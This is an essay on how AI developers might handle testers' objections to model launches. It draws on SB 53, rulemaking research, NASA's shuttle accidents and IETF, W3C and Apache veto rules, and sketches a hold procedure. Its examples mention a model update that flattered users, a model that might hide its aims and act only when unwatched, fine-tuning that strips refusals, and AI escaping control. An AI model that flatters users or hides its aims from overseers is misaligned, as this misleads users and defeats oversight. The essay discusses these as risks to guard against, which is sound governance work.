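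In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse and asked for a faster evacuation of Afghans who had helped the United States. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, read the message and replied. Kabul fell about a month after the warning. Blinken later told Congress that some of what the staff proposed was already under way. That may well be true, but a reader can't tell from his reply whether the warning sped anything up. The Victorian researchers avoided this problem by asking organisations directly whether they had acted because of the coroner.

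The promised time would be too long for an AI launch, since even 30 working days is six weeks. The separate deadline for an acknowledgement makes more sense. A tester who hears nothing for two days knows the message may not have arrived and can send it again.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and gives some AI staff a legal right to a response. It requires large developers to provide a process for anonymous internal reports. A developer counts as large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

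The developer must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it may leave out anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. The same law forbids developers to punish covered employees for taking such information, with reasonable cause, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with authority over them.

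Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can use the process. They must believe in good faith that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

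HH's testers would have had no right to use this process. Their job was to judge ChatGPT's tone and probably didn't include responsibility for critical safety incidents, and HH's flattery doesn't meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. The act also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, but OpenAI's didn't cover flattery, so the testers would have had no case on that ground either.

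The monthly update must say more than an acknowledgement would, but it need not give reasons. A developer could truthfully write for six months that it was still investigating and had taken no action, and never explain why. But it would have to repeat this every month, and its directors would see the responses each quarter, which gives executives some reason to finish. A month is too long to wait when the objection is to an imminent launch. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make to the state, but the act requires no such summary of internal reports, so the public may never learn how well the monthly updates work.

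### Does answering everyone slow decisions down?

Replying takes time, and not every concern deserves much of it. In the Victorian study, 71 of the 90 organisations estimated that their response to the coroner had cost less than $20,000, including 20 that estimated no cost. One estimated more than $100,000. A tester's remark about a chatbot should take much less work to answer than a coroner's findings about a death, but a company that has to answer hundreds of remarks before each launch could still lose days.

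US regulators have had a much heavier duty for decades. An agency that wants to issue a regulation normally has to publish a draft, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. If it ignores a comment that a court considers significant, the court can strike the regulation down. Critics argue that agencies protect themselves by writing very long justifications, and that some give up on regulations and rely on informal guidance instead. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, made this argument in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), and people have called the problem ossification ever since.

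The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found in 2012 that since 1981 the agency responsible for workplace safety had taken more than seven years on average to produce a standard. But besides replying to comments, the agency had to analyse costs, consult small businesses and cope with changes in political priorities, so the average doesn't show how much of the delay came from the duty to answer.

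Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim on far more regulations. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they compared federal regulations subject to more procedures with those subject to fewer. The procedures did not generally slow agencies down and may even have sped them up, though this benefit seemed to shrink or reverse over time. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), they found that the Interior Department continued to issue many regulations from 1950 to 1990, often fairly quickly.

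Richard Pierce, another law professor, answered them the same year in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He objected that most regulations are minor and attract little opposition, so their speed is weak evidence about the few that matter most and are likely to be challenged in court. Measuring from the published draft also misses any years an agency spent beforehand preparing for hostile comments. Regulations that agencies never started because they expected trouble don't appear in the data.

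Both sides may be right about different regulations. If so, a duty to answer would add little delay to an AI launch that raises a few routine concerns, but could add a lot to a contested one, where the product team expects someone to challenge its reply. Agencies seem to write so much because they fear losing in court. A company can avoid most of that pressure by limiting how objectors can contest a bad reply, for example to one appeal within two days. Its replies would then be shorter, and probably more careless, than a court would tolerate.

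Agencies also save time by answering each argument once instead of replying to every comment. The Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, many of them identical or fake, and did not reply to each one. An AI developer could group ten testers' complaints about a model's tone and answer them together, as long as someone checks that they are the same complaint. One tester's remark that HH felt slightly off and another's that it flattered users might have looked like separate minor points, although they were probably about the same fault.

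### What happens when nobody replies?

If a company never answers its testers' concerns, they may stop raising them. Hospitals have studied this problem because they depend on staff to report mistakes and near misses. *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans et al., 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six hospitals in South Australia. Lack of feedback was the most common obstacle to reporting in both groups, cited by 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses.

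Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked in consulting, finance, media and other industries. Most could recall a time they had kept a concern from their bosses. About a quarter said one reason was that speaking up would make no difference. Slightly more feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers, and a prompt reply would not necessarily remove that fear.

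These are people's explanations for their own silence, and they may prefer blaming management to admitting that they were busy or afraid. Some people also persist without a satisfactory answer, as the 2000 audit of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found. But the people in that audit had already taken a formal and risky step. A tester who feels vaguely uneasy about a chatbot may be much more easily discouraged from speaking up.

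The tone of a refusal seems to matter as well. In *Voice resilience*, King, Ryan and Van Dyne (2019) found that people whose suggestions had been turned down were more willing to speak up again if the refusal came with a considerate explanation. That is encouraging for a company that will reject most of its testers' objections, as it probably should if most are wrong. But the research concerned suggestions in general, and someone who believes a product will hurt people may find a refusal harder to accept.

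A randomised trial in American hospitals suggests that inviting concerns can backfire. Tucker and Singer (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, evaluated an 18-month programme in which senior managers visited wards and other work areas, asked staff about problems and were supposed to help solve them. On average, the programme worsened nurses' view of their hospital's efforts to improve. Results were better where managers took on easily solved problems, and where a senior manager was responsible for getting problems solved. The researchers think those areas did better because staff saw more action on problems.

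The trial didn't test written replies, but it suggests that AI developers shouldn't ask testers to report every doubt unless someone has the time and authority to act on some of them. Many doubts about a model's manner would take fairly little work to act on. If a tester says that a model flatters people, an engineer can score a few hundred conversations for flattery that afternoon, and the result will answer the tester better than a written thank-you.

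## Which objections should count when nobody can yet test them?

An engineer can score conversations for flattery only after somebody has named flattery as the problem. In the formal review of HH, the sycophantic GPT-4o update, some testers apparently said only that it felt slightly off. A company has to decide whether a remark like that should trigger a hold, a reply or nothing, and the decision should depend on why the tester has no evidence.

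- A hunch is a concern that nobody has yet put into a form that a test could check, such as the feeling that HH was off.
- A costly concern is one that people know how to test, but only with a lot of time, money or risk. To learn whether a chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it, a company might have to follow several hundred people for three months.
- An untestable worry is one that no known observation could settle. Suppose a tester fears that a model has hidden aims and will act on them only when it is certain that nobody is watching. A clean test result would fit that fear as well as it fits a harmless model.

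These labels depend on what people currently know how to test, so a concern's label can change. If researchers found a reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings, the fear of hidden aims would become a costly concern. Many worries that sound untestable are probably hunches that nobody has spent an hour examining.

### Turning "it feels off" into a test

To turn a feeling into a prediction, the tester can start with the conversation that prompted it. Suppose a tester told HH about a plan to leave a steady job and sell hand-painted umbrellas, and HH called the plan brave. Asked what a better answer would have contained, the tester might mention a question about savings. That supplies most of a prediction that HH will be more likely than the previous version to praise a user's plan without mentioning an obvious flaw.

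A colleague can then write 200 flawed plans, give each one to both versions, and shuffle the 400 answers so the scorers don't know which version wrote each answer. At a minute per answer, the scoring takes one person less than seven hours. The tester and the product team should agree beforehand on what result would matter, because otherwise they will argue about it afterwards.

If the old version ignores the flaw 20% of the time and HH does so 35% of the time, a test of this size has about a 92% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. If HH's rate is only 25%, the chance falls to about 22%. Finding no significant difference would therefore be strong evidence against a large change but weak evidence against a small one. GG, the version that HH replaced, was also too sycophantic, so the engineers would have needed to score an older model as well for comparison.

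Testers can also be wrong about what bothered them, and a sensible test of the wrong thing will then find no problem. A blind comparison avoids this. The tester reads 40 pairs of unlabelled answers, one from each version, and picks the answer in each pair that feels off. Someone who is guessing has less than a 1% chance of picking the new version 28 or more times. A tester who does so has noticed a real difference, even if they can't describe it, and engineers can read the pairs to work out what it is. The difference may still be harmless, since a new version is supposed to be different.

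### What six organisations accept as an objection

NASA's rules for dissent are one attempt to define which objections count, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has another. Each of its final reviewers, called area directors, can block a document by entering a position called a DISCUSS. *DISCUSS Criteria* (Nottingham, 2023) reproduces the rules for when they may do so. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, refers formal objections to a council when its staff can't resolve them.

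At the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers write free software, qualified contributors can veto code changes. American courts decide which public comments a government agency must answer before it issues a regulation. In Holacracy, a system for running organisations without conventional managers, a group adopts a proposal unless a member raises a valid objection.

| | What must the objector provide? | What does not count? | What would happen to "it feels off"? |
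|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Data and "a clear and sound rationale" | "Vague or unyielding opposition" | The project would deal with it informally |
| IETF | A written explanation of a fault, such as a security hole | Matters of style, preference or settled argument | The reviewer could get one postponement |
| W3C | "A compelling case", with evidence | Vague claims such as "this is bad for privacy" | Staff would try to mediate, but the council would probably overrule it |
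| Apache | A technical justification | A veto without one | The veto would be void |
| US courts | A specific point that could affect the regulation | Points that would make no difference | The agency could ignore it |
| Holacracy | A reasoned argument that the proposal would do harm | Possible harm that the group could correct in time | The person running the meeting would ask what lay behind it |

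NASA's rule became stricter, at least in tone, in June 2020. A memo renamed the Dissenting Opinion a Formal Dissent because the old name "implies that the dissent could be based on something other than data". Slides issued the following month also require a clear and sound rationale, which is not the same as data. The engineer who opposed launching Challenger in the cold had a sound reason to fear stiff rubber seals but very little data. A manager who applied the memo literally could have refused to hear that objection, although the rationale alone should have been enough for a hearing.

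The IETF is more specific. A director may block a standard that is impossible to implement, would create serious security holes or would damage the internet if many people used it. The list is not exhaustive, but it gives authors a fair idea of which objections to expect. The rules also forbid "IOU" objections, in which a director in effect writes, "I think there's something wrong here, and I'll tell you what it is later". That director should instead ask to defer the document or, if somebody has already deferred it, let it through.

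A director may, however, block a document to ask about something specific. IETF's *Handling IESG Ballot Positions* describes a "discuss discuss", for a director who thinks an issue may be important but suspects that the authors had a good reason for their choice. Though unsure, this director can point to a passage and ask a question about it. Asking a specific question seems a reasonable minimum for a tester as well. A tester who asks "Why does it praise every plan I describe?" gives the product team something to investigate, unlike one who says only "I don't like it".

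Apache contributors can veto only code changes, and they must show why a change is bad, for example because it weakens security or slows the software down. They cannot veto a release, which needs at least three votes in favour and more for than against. Objectors therefore have most power while the work is still easy to alter. An AI developer could give a tester's hunch more weight a month before launch than on the day before, which would also give testers a reason to speak early. The W3C moved in this direction when it added a stage for settling problems with a new group's charter before members vote on it. It hopes this will reduce formal objections that could have been avoided by fixing small problems (W3C, 2025).

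Under the American rule, an objection can count if it is important, even if it is unproven. In a 1973 case about pollution limits for cement plants, a federal appeals court held that a comment must pass a "threshold requirement of materiality" before an agency has to respond. The comment has to show why an alleged mistake might have affected the result. The Supreme Court quoted this test with approval in 1978. Under such a rule, HH's testers would have had to explain why it would matter if the model flattered people, without having to prove that it did.

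Holacracy also treats an objection about possible but uncertain harm as valid only if significant harm could occur before the group had a chance to adapt. Practitioners call a proposal without that risk "safe enough to try". Most complaints about a chatbot's tone would not count as valid objections under this rule, because the company can restore the old version within a day. HH is a reason for some caution here, since a user in a crisis could have come to harm before OpenAI noticed the fault.

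The person who runs a Holacracy meeting may judge whether an objector has given a reasoned argument, but not whether the argument is correct. Some Apache projects similarly let a contributor confirm that a colleague's veto is valid without agreeing with it. An AI developer should probably separate the two judgments in the same way. If the manager who screens objections may also reject the ones that seem wrong, that manager can decide the matter without the objector ever getting a hearing.

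### Columbia's engineers needed pictures to justify taking pictures

All six rules put some burden on the objector. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows the danger of making that burden too heavy. Foam from the fuel tank struck the shuttle's left wing 81.9 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three requests, made while Columbia was in orbit, for pictures of the wing that military cameras might have provided.

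The day after launch, staff reviewing the film noticed the strike, and the head of their group made the first request for better pictures. Engineers from NASA and its contractors then formed a team to assess the damage. They agreed that without better pictures they could not narrow their estimates, which could range from acceptable to "horrible". On the sixth day of the flight, a contractor's manager telephoned one NASA manager on their behalf, and Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, emailed another.

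The next morning NASA asked the Defense Department to prepare to take pictures, then cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. None knew of one, and she did not ask the engineers analysing the strike. Another manager told Rocha's co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need".

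Nobody explained what that meant. When investigators later asked the engineers, most of them shrugged. They had discussed the phrase at their meeting that afternoon and concluded that their need was important but they couldn't call it mandatory. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", showed it to a colleague, and never sent it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. Columbia broke up on 1 February as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

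In the terms used here, the engineers had a costly concern, though it may not have taken much to test. Ham worried that turning the shuttle for the cameras would interrupt its experiments and delay the mission. Managers also believed the pictures would be poor. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the cameras could capture, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had asked what taking the pictures would require.

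After the accident, the board had NASA study what it could have done about the damage. NASA found that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough. According to notes that the investigators obtained, Ham had said that even if NASA saw damage, it could do nothing about it. If that had been true, it would have been a good argument against taking pictures, because a test that can't change any decision isn't worth running.

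The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had put the engineers in an "untenable position", because they had to prove the danger without the pictures that could reveal it. Managers did not hold reassuring evidence to the same standard. They relied on an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, who expected only minor damage but was not an expert on the different material along the front edge of the wing. The board argues that when lives are at risk and uncertainty is high, qualitative and even intuitive judgments are more appropriate than the usual demand for numbers.

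The case supports requiring an objector to name a useful check, but not to predict its result. It doesn't show that any engineer's worry should stop a mission, because the board studied one worry that it knew had turned out to be right, and engineers had seen many earlier foam strikes do only minor damage. Rocha's team could have met the narrower standard on the sixth day, as could a tester who wanted 200 conversations scored for flattery.

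There are other arguments against strict rules. When the IETF was debating its criteria, one participant warned that hard rules would not help in ordinary cases and would force wrong decisions in exceptional ones (IETF mailing list, 2006). The W3C considered appointing a technical director to settle objections, but saw a difficulty because objections "are rarely only technical" (W3C, 2023). For example, a tester may have no objection to a model itself but object that the company is about to market it to teenagers. A rule that admits only technical faults would exclude this objection.

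### When an objection serves another purpose

The main argument for stricter rules is that people can misuse lenient ones by raising tactical objections, meaning objections made to gain something other than a fix for the stated problem. Some US senators use their holds this way. At an AI developer, a team might object to a launch because its own model is competing for the same computers, or because it wants more staff.

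Sincere objectors can cause similar delays. The IETF's rules describe review as "potentially an endless process", because a person who reads the same document repeatedly over some years may find different problems each time. The W3C expects objectors to make their own case, partly because its council would otherwise be overwhelmed. It also fears that people would bring more and more decisions to the council if they could rely on it to do their research.

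Language models make this problem worse, since a tester can now use one to list 30 plausible concerns about a launch in a minute. Under an IETF rule, a director may consult outside reviewers but must understand and agree with any point taken from them, and may not paste in a review that the director can't defend. A company could limit the problem by applying the same rule to objections that a model helped to write.

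Nobody knows how common tactical objections would be at an AI developer, but the fear of reprisal among staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that silence may be the bigger risk. A company that has just introduced holds should therefore probably start with a low bar for objections and raise it if people abuse the holds. Starting with a high bar is riskier because the company would never hear the objections it discouraged.

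### A low bar at first and a higher one later

A company can apply different standards to an objection at different stages. The IETF asks for very little at first. Its area directors form a steering group, the IESG, whose voting rules let a director defer a document until the next meeting just by asking for more time to read it (IESG, 2025). A second deferral needs the consent of the group's chair and should be very unusual. To block the document after that, the director must explain the problem in writing.

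A lone director usually can't block a document for long. If the document comes back to a second meeting with enough votes to pass and only one director still blocking it, the group approves it unless another director has supported the objection in writing. The IETF dates this rule to late 2008. Before that, overriding a lone director took a special vote for which everyone had to read the document.

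A tester could hold an AI launch for one working day by describing what they noticed and where. To extend the hold, the tester would have to name a check and say how long it would take, or find a colleague who shared the concern. This would suit hunches well, because turning a hunch into a prediction takes about a day.

A simple calculation shows why a second supporter should be required later rather than at the start. Suppose five people test each model, and each has a 40% chance of noticing a real fault and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound model. If they judge independently and any one of them can trigger a hold, the company will hold 92% of faulty models and 41% of sound ones. If two must agree, it will hold only 8% of sound models but miss a third of faulty ones. The company may be able to tolerate a one-day hold on 41% of sound launches, but not a two-week hold.

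Requiring a supporter also works poorly when only one person understands the problem. A director at the IETF can vote "No Objection" because a document is outside their expertise and they trust their colleagues. If the only security specialist blocks a document, the others may have no opinion, and the block will fail for lack of support. A company could let specialists renew holds alone within their own field, or it could ask an outside expert for a second opinion.

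### No repeats without new evidence

The IETF also bars directors from blocking a document over issues that others have already raised and discussed. Its *Handling Ballot Positions* (2022) says the final review is not meant to "reopen old issues or nit pick". A director can still repeat a point they believe nobody properly addressed. This exception is sensible, but it is also a large loophole because the objector decides when it applies.

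A second IETF rule, that directors should not raise new issues about unchanged text they have already reviewed, is harder to justify for AI. The rule protects authors from repeated rounds of complaints, but a tester who notices that a model encourages self-harm should not have to keep quiet because they missed it in an earlier review. An AI developer would do better to ask whether the tester has new evidence, such as a conversation with the model or a test result, or is only repeating an earlier objection more forcefully.

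The Columbia accident shows why a company should treat a known problem as new evidence when it returns in a much more serious form. NASA's managers had accepted falling foam as no threat to safety at a formal review one mission earlier. The investigators thought this discouraged people from calling the strike on Columbia dangerous, because doing so would have contradicted an agreed position that many of them had helped to reach. But the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger than the objects the engineers' damage model was designed for.

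### Giving each tester a limited number of holds

A company could also ration holds, so that using one on a trivial matter leaves fewer for serious ones. In 2005 the economist Alessandra Casella proposed a similar system for committees, called storable votes. Members receive one vote for each decision but can save votes and cast several on a decision they care about more. This lets a minority sometimes win on the matters it cares about most. In laboratory experiments that Casella ran with Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey, groups' gains were close to what the theory predicted, although participants did not follow the best strategy exactly.

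Rationing holds would change when people use them. Suppose a tester has one hold for the next five launches, and each launch raises a concern whose seriousness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. To maximize the average seriousness of the concern the hold is used on, the tester should use it at the first launch only if the concern scores above 0.74. The threshold then falls to 0.70, 0.63 and 0.50, and at the last launch the tester should use the hold for any concern. Testers would therefore have less reason to use a hold on a trivial concern at first, and more reason just before it expires. Letting them carry unused holds forward would largely remove that effect.

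Rationing holds can also silence the best testers, who may find three real faults in a bad month. Tennis solved this problem for line calls by taking away a challenge only when the player was wrong. Similarly, a tester should get a hold back if the check finds a fault, and perhaps also if the check was reasonable but found nothing.

Storable votes work partly because members lose nothing personally by casting them. Testers who fear annoying a manager already limit how often they object, and a formal limit might make them save a hold for a disaster that never happens. The limit should apply only to holds, so that anyone can still record an objection and get an answer. I would not be surprised if most companies never needed the limit.

 

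### Keeping score

Publishing the outcomes of past objections lets everyone see whether objections are usually worth the delay. The W3C publishes every formal objection, even those later withdrawn, although its staff remove the names from those that are easy to settle. Its public index of council decisions lists ten cases under the current process. The council overruled the objection in five and upheld it in one, which concerned a plan to declare a device-vibration standard obsolete. Its members unanimously adopted the staff's recommendation in three others and left the decision to the chief executive in one.

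The one-in-ten success rate may make the record look worse than it is, because it leaves out objections that staff settled before they reached the council. Staff have up to 90 days to investigate and mediate. The W3C also says that an objection it overrules may still have some merit. An AI developer should therefore score an objection by what the check or the launch later revealed, not by whether management agreed with it at the time.

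Scores for individual testers would be unreliable for years. If two of a tester's five objections turn out to be right, the tester's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. Testers who knew they were being scored might also stick to faults that are easy to confirm and keep quiet about odd feelings that no metric captures. Until each tester has a large number of scored objections, it would be safer to publish results by type of concern, such as tone or honesty, without naming anyone.

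### Worries that stay untestable

Some worries can't be turned into predictions. A hold doesn't help with these, because staff have nothing to check. But the worries may still be right, and a company that ignores them entirely is assuming that whatever it can't measure is harmless.

The IETF lets a director who thinks a document is fundamentally flawed vote "Abstain" and explain why, which puts the opposition on record without blocking the document. A director who believes that publication could seriously damage the internet may still block it, but under the rules this should be extremely rare. The W3C's council can overrule an objection and still name the parts that deserve investigation later. Either practice would record an untestable worry in the launch decision, so that someone could return to it if a test became available.

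How much the worry should count then depends largely on Holacracy's question about time. A worry without evidence should rarely prevent a launch that the company can reverse. A company that plans to publish a model's weights could first offer the model only through its own service for three months, to see how people use it.

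## Which combination keeps objections effective without stalling launches?

Once a company has decided which objections count, it has to decide what happens when someone raises one. The table compares the four rules that could apply to a single objection. It omits comply or explain, which suits a company's standing rules better.

| | Cost to the objector | Cost to the decision-maker | Longest delay | How people evade it | Strength of the evidence |
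|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation ladder | Time, and often fear of reprisal | Hearings, and a reason for each refusal | None, unless the launch waits for the appeal, which can take months | Launching before anyone hears the appeal | Good on delay and fear at the NRC, weak on whether decisions improve |
| Expiring hold | Being known as the person who stopped the launch | Lost days, perhaps while a rival launches | The fixed limit, if the company also caps the total | Waiting for it to run out, or placing a new one | Weak, since it comes from legislatures and councils |
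| Reasoned override | A few minutes checking that the summary is fair | An hour or two of writing, and a document that a court may see | About a day | Never recording the concern as an objection, or writing stock phrases | Mixed, since medical trials found no clear benefit from the reason alone |
| Duty to answer | A few minutes writing the concern down | Staff time for each reply | None, unless the launch waits for the reply | Replying on time without answering | Fair on how often replies arrive, weak on whether they lead to action |

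The escalation ladder and the duty to answer have the longest records, but those records include many failures. Neither rule delays a launch by itself, so a decision-maker can comply with both after the product has launched.

### When disagreement disciplines a decision-maker

*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) offers an economic theory of why an executive would heed subordinates who disagree. It models an organisation as two people, a decision-maker who has some information about which project is better and chooses one, and an implementer who carries it out and may lack that information. Dissent here means that the two prefer different projects, whether or not anyone objects aloud.

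The staff who implement a project have influence because it needs their effort to succeed. Suppose an executive can launch a model now or repair it first, and values a successful launch twice as much as a successful repair. Let p be the chance that launching is the right choice. If staff work equally hard on either option, launching is worth 2p to the executive and repairing is worth 1 − p, so the executive launches whenever p is above 1/3.

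Suppose that staff dislike the launch and work on it so half-heartedly that its chance of success halves. Launching is then worth p, and the executive launches only if p is above 0.5. With these invented numbers, the staff's reluctance exactly cancels the executive's bias, but it also damages good launches. If p is 0.8, the executive still launches, and the chance of success falls from 80% to 40%.

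Landier and his co-authors find that dissent makes the decision-maker rely more on objective information but lowers the implementer's motivation. Dissent also makes the decision more credible, because staff who know that an executive wouldn't risk launching on weak evidence can infer from a launch that the evidence is good.

The testers of HH, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and then withdrew, had no such influence. Once they finished their vibe check, the launch needed no more work from them, so OpenAI could disregard them without disrupting the launch. A hold would have made the launch depend on them for a few more days, without anyone having to do their job badly.

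Some evidence for the theory comes from large American companies. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005), in *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, counted top executives as independent if they had joined the company before its current chief executive took over. Between 1992 and 2002, companies with a smaller share of independent executives were less profitable, and their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions. The published version, *Bottom-up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues, 2013), reports the same pattern.

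The measure is rough because the researchers knew the joining date of only one executive in 4,307 of the working paper's 11,179 company-years. These are also correlations. A company in trouble may replace its managers, so poor results could cause the lack of independent executives. The researchers adjust for some of this, including how long the chief executive had been in the job.

In their explanation of how independent executives restrain a chief executive, unconvinced subordinates can shirk, alter orders slightly or lie about whether a plan is feasible. Such resistance can also do harm at an AI developer, where an engineer who skimped on a launch's safeguards because they opposed it would make the launch more dangerous.

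Some AI staff have seen an open threat to resign as a way to influence their company. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner writes that he wanted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign over a military contract in 2026. Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal and guesses that Dean never made the threat. Fortune (2026) reported in September that departing staff were asking former colleagues whether they still wanted to work for AI companies. A resignation threat may work for someone the company can't replace, but most testers aren't in that position.

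### Why the rules work better together

A hold delays a launch, but the product team can wait it out if nobody has to answer the objection. Without a hold, a required answer can come too late. Turner sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a 25-page proposal for limits on the military contract. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied, and Google signed a few weeks later. This is one side's account, and it concerns a contract, not a launch. But even a firm two-month deadline for replying would have let Google sign first.

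Someone outside the launch team needs to read each override, or it may do no more than the fax that cleared Challenger. The requirement to write one also needs a trigger that managers can't avoid. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), on military AI, describes how a government could escape a duty to notify by never making the internal finding that triggers it. The paper proposes attaching the duty to the authorisation itself. An AI developer could do the same by requiring every launch approval to list the open objections or state that there are none. A manager who left out an objection by quietly treating it as feedback would then be signing a false statement.

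This would add little paperwork. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that some regulatory frameworks, including one from the European Commission, already require developers to give their reasons for deploying a model. Those explanations usually leave out the objection.

### A sample procedure

The following procedure is only an illustration. Its deadlines are guesses, and no AI developer has published results from anything like it.

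| Working day | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A tester records what they noticed and where, and the release system blocks the launch | Any tester |
| 1 | Triage: a reviewer questions the tester, merges duplicates and agrees on a check | A duty reviewer from outside the product team |
| 2 to 4 | Staff run the check during the hold | The evaluation team |
| 5 | The tester receives the result and a written answer | The product team |
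| 6 | Launch, repair or signed override | The decision-maker |
| A month after launch | Review of whether the fault appeared | Someone who took no part in the launch |

The duty reviewer can return an objection that doesn't describe anything, but can't reject one for being wrong. If the reviewer and the tester settle the objection on the first day, the launch goes ahead. If staff haven't finished the check by day 4, the hold continues for up to three more days.

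The decision-maker can end the hold early, but only by signing an override that explains why the launch can't wait for the result. An outside reader receives every override before the launch. If the product team hasn't answered the objection, the hold stays in place.

All the objections to one launch share a limit of ten working days, so testers can't prolong a hold by taking turns objecting. After that, the decision-maker may launch without waiting for further checks, but still has to answer the objections and sign. A new fault with new evidence would justify an exception.

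The delay would usually be modest. Suppose a company makes 12 launches a year and testers object to four of them, each time on the eve of the launch. If triage settles two objections in a day each and the other two take six working days each, the company loses 14 working days a year. An objection recorded six working days before the planned date needn't delay the launch, which is a good reason to hold the vibe check early.

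OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra but still released the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company would eventually release it. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) says people heralded it as a "generational leap". Because the pause was only partial, these dates don't show how much it delayed the launch.

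The closest published proposal would let staff stop work even faster. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of thinking). Any staff member who feared extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run at once. They might have to justify the halt within an hour, and a credible threat would go to the project's board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say.

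Her reasons are that technical staff will probably see a danger first and that an AI might escape control very quickly. She compares the power to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. She recognises that someone could use the power for sabotage, and suggests that staff might instead request a pause from a team that must respond quickly. The risk of sabotage is lower for a launch hold that ends within days, and an instant stop is less necessary because a launch has a planned date.

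### Three objections on the clock

The delays in this table count from the day of the objection. The results are conjecture, including the one for HH.

| | Delay | Likely result | The main guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH feels slightly off | 6 working days | Repair | Triage would have led the testers to name flattery |
| A model with downloadable weights may help someone make a weapon | About 30 days | Repair, or release only through the company's own service | The chance of a fault and the harm it would do |
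| A model may be hiding its aims | 2 working days | Launch, with the worry on record | The worry is wrong |

If a tester had objected to HH on the morning of Thursday 24 April 2025, just before the release began, the duty reviewer would have asked on Friday what "off" meant. Staff would have tested for flattery from Monday to Wednesday, and the tester would have had an answer on Thursday 1 May. The decision would have been due on 2 May, the day OpenAI published its long account of what had gone wrong.

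Triage is the weakest step in this run. Suppose the tester had a 70% chance of naming flattery, and the test would have detected it 92% of the time, as in the earlier example of 200 flawed plans. The procedure would then have caught the fault about 64% of the time. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* raises the same doubt by asking what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

The executive could still have signed an override after a bad result. Staff should have run the same test on any repaired version, since Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a hasty patch can reinforce bad behaviour.

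A hold on a model with downloadable weights needs a longer time limit. A tester might find that a little extra training removes the model's refusals, and fear that the model could then help someone make a biological weapon. Specialists would have to check this, and if the fault exists, they would take perhaps 20 days on average to find it. They would then have a 14% chance of finding it within three days and a 78% chance within 30 days.

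The company should set this longer limit before testing starts, since any extension agreed later will look like a defeat for one side. If the chance of a fault was 10% at first, 30 days without finding one would reduce it to about 2.4%. That may still be too high if the harm would be very large. A promise to withdraw the model would be useless after publication, and the review a month later could only help with the next one. An override for such a release should therefore need the board's approval.

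The reviewer and the tester would spend the first day looking for a useful test of the worry about hidden aims. If they agreed that no result could settle it, the hold would end. On the second day, the product team would write down what it couldn't rule out and what discovery might make a test possible, and the decision-maker would sign a short override. At the next launch, the company could cite the same answer unless somebody had new evidence.

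If the concern is well founded, this procedure offers little protection beyond whatever limits the company puts on the model in its own service. If the company plans to publish the weights, the concern should go to the board, which can decide against publishing.

### Who hears an appeal against the chief executive?

A tester who thinks the written answer doesn't address their objection should have one appeal, to someone who doesn't report to the decision-maker. Such an appeal is hardest to arrange when the decision-maker is the chief executive.

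Independent directors, the obvious choice, have a mixed record. The 2005 paper by Landier and colleagues reviews earlier research and finds no evidence that independent boards make companies more profitable, although they seem to pay more attention to performance when deciding whether to replace a chief executive. Executives who were there before the chief executive look more promising in that paper, but a company still run by its founder has hardly any of them.

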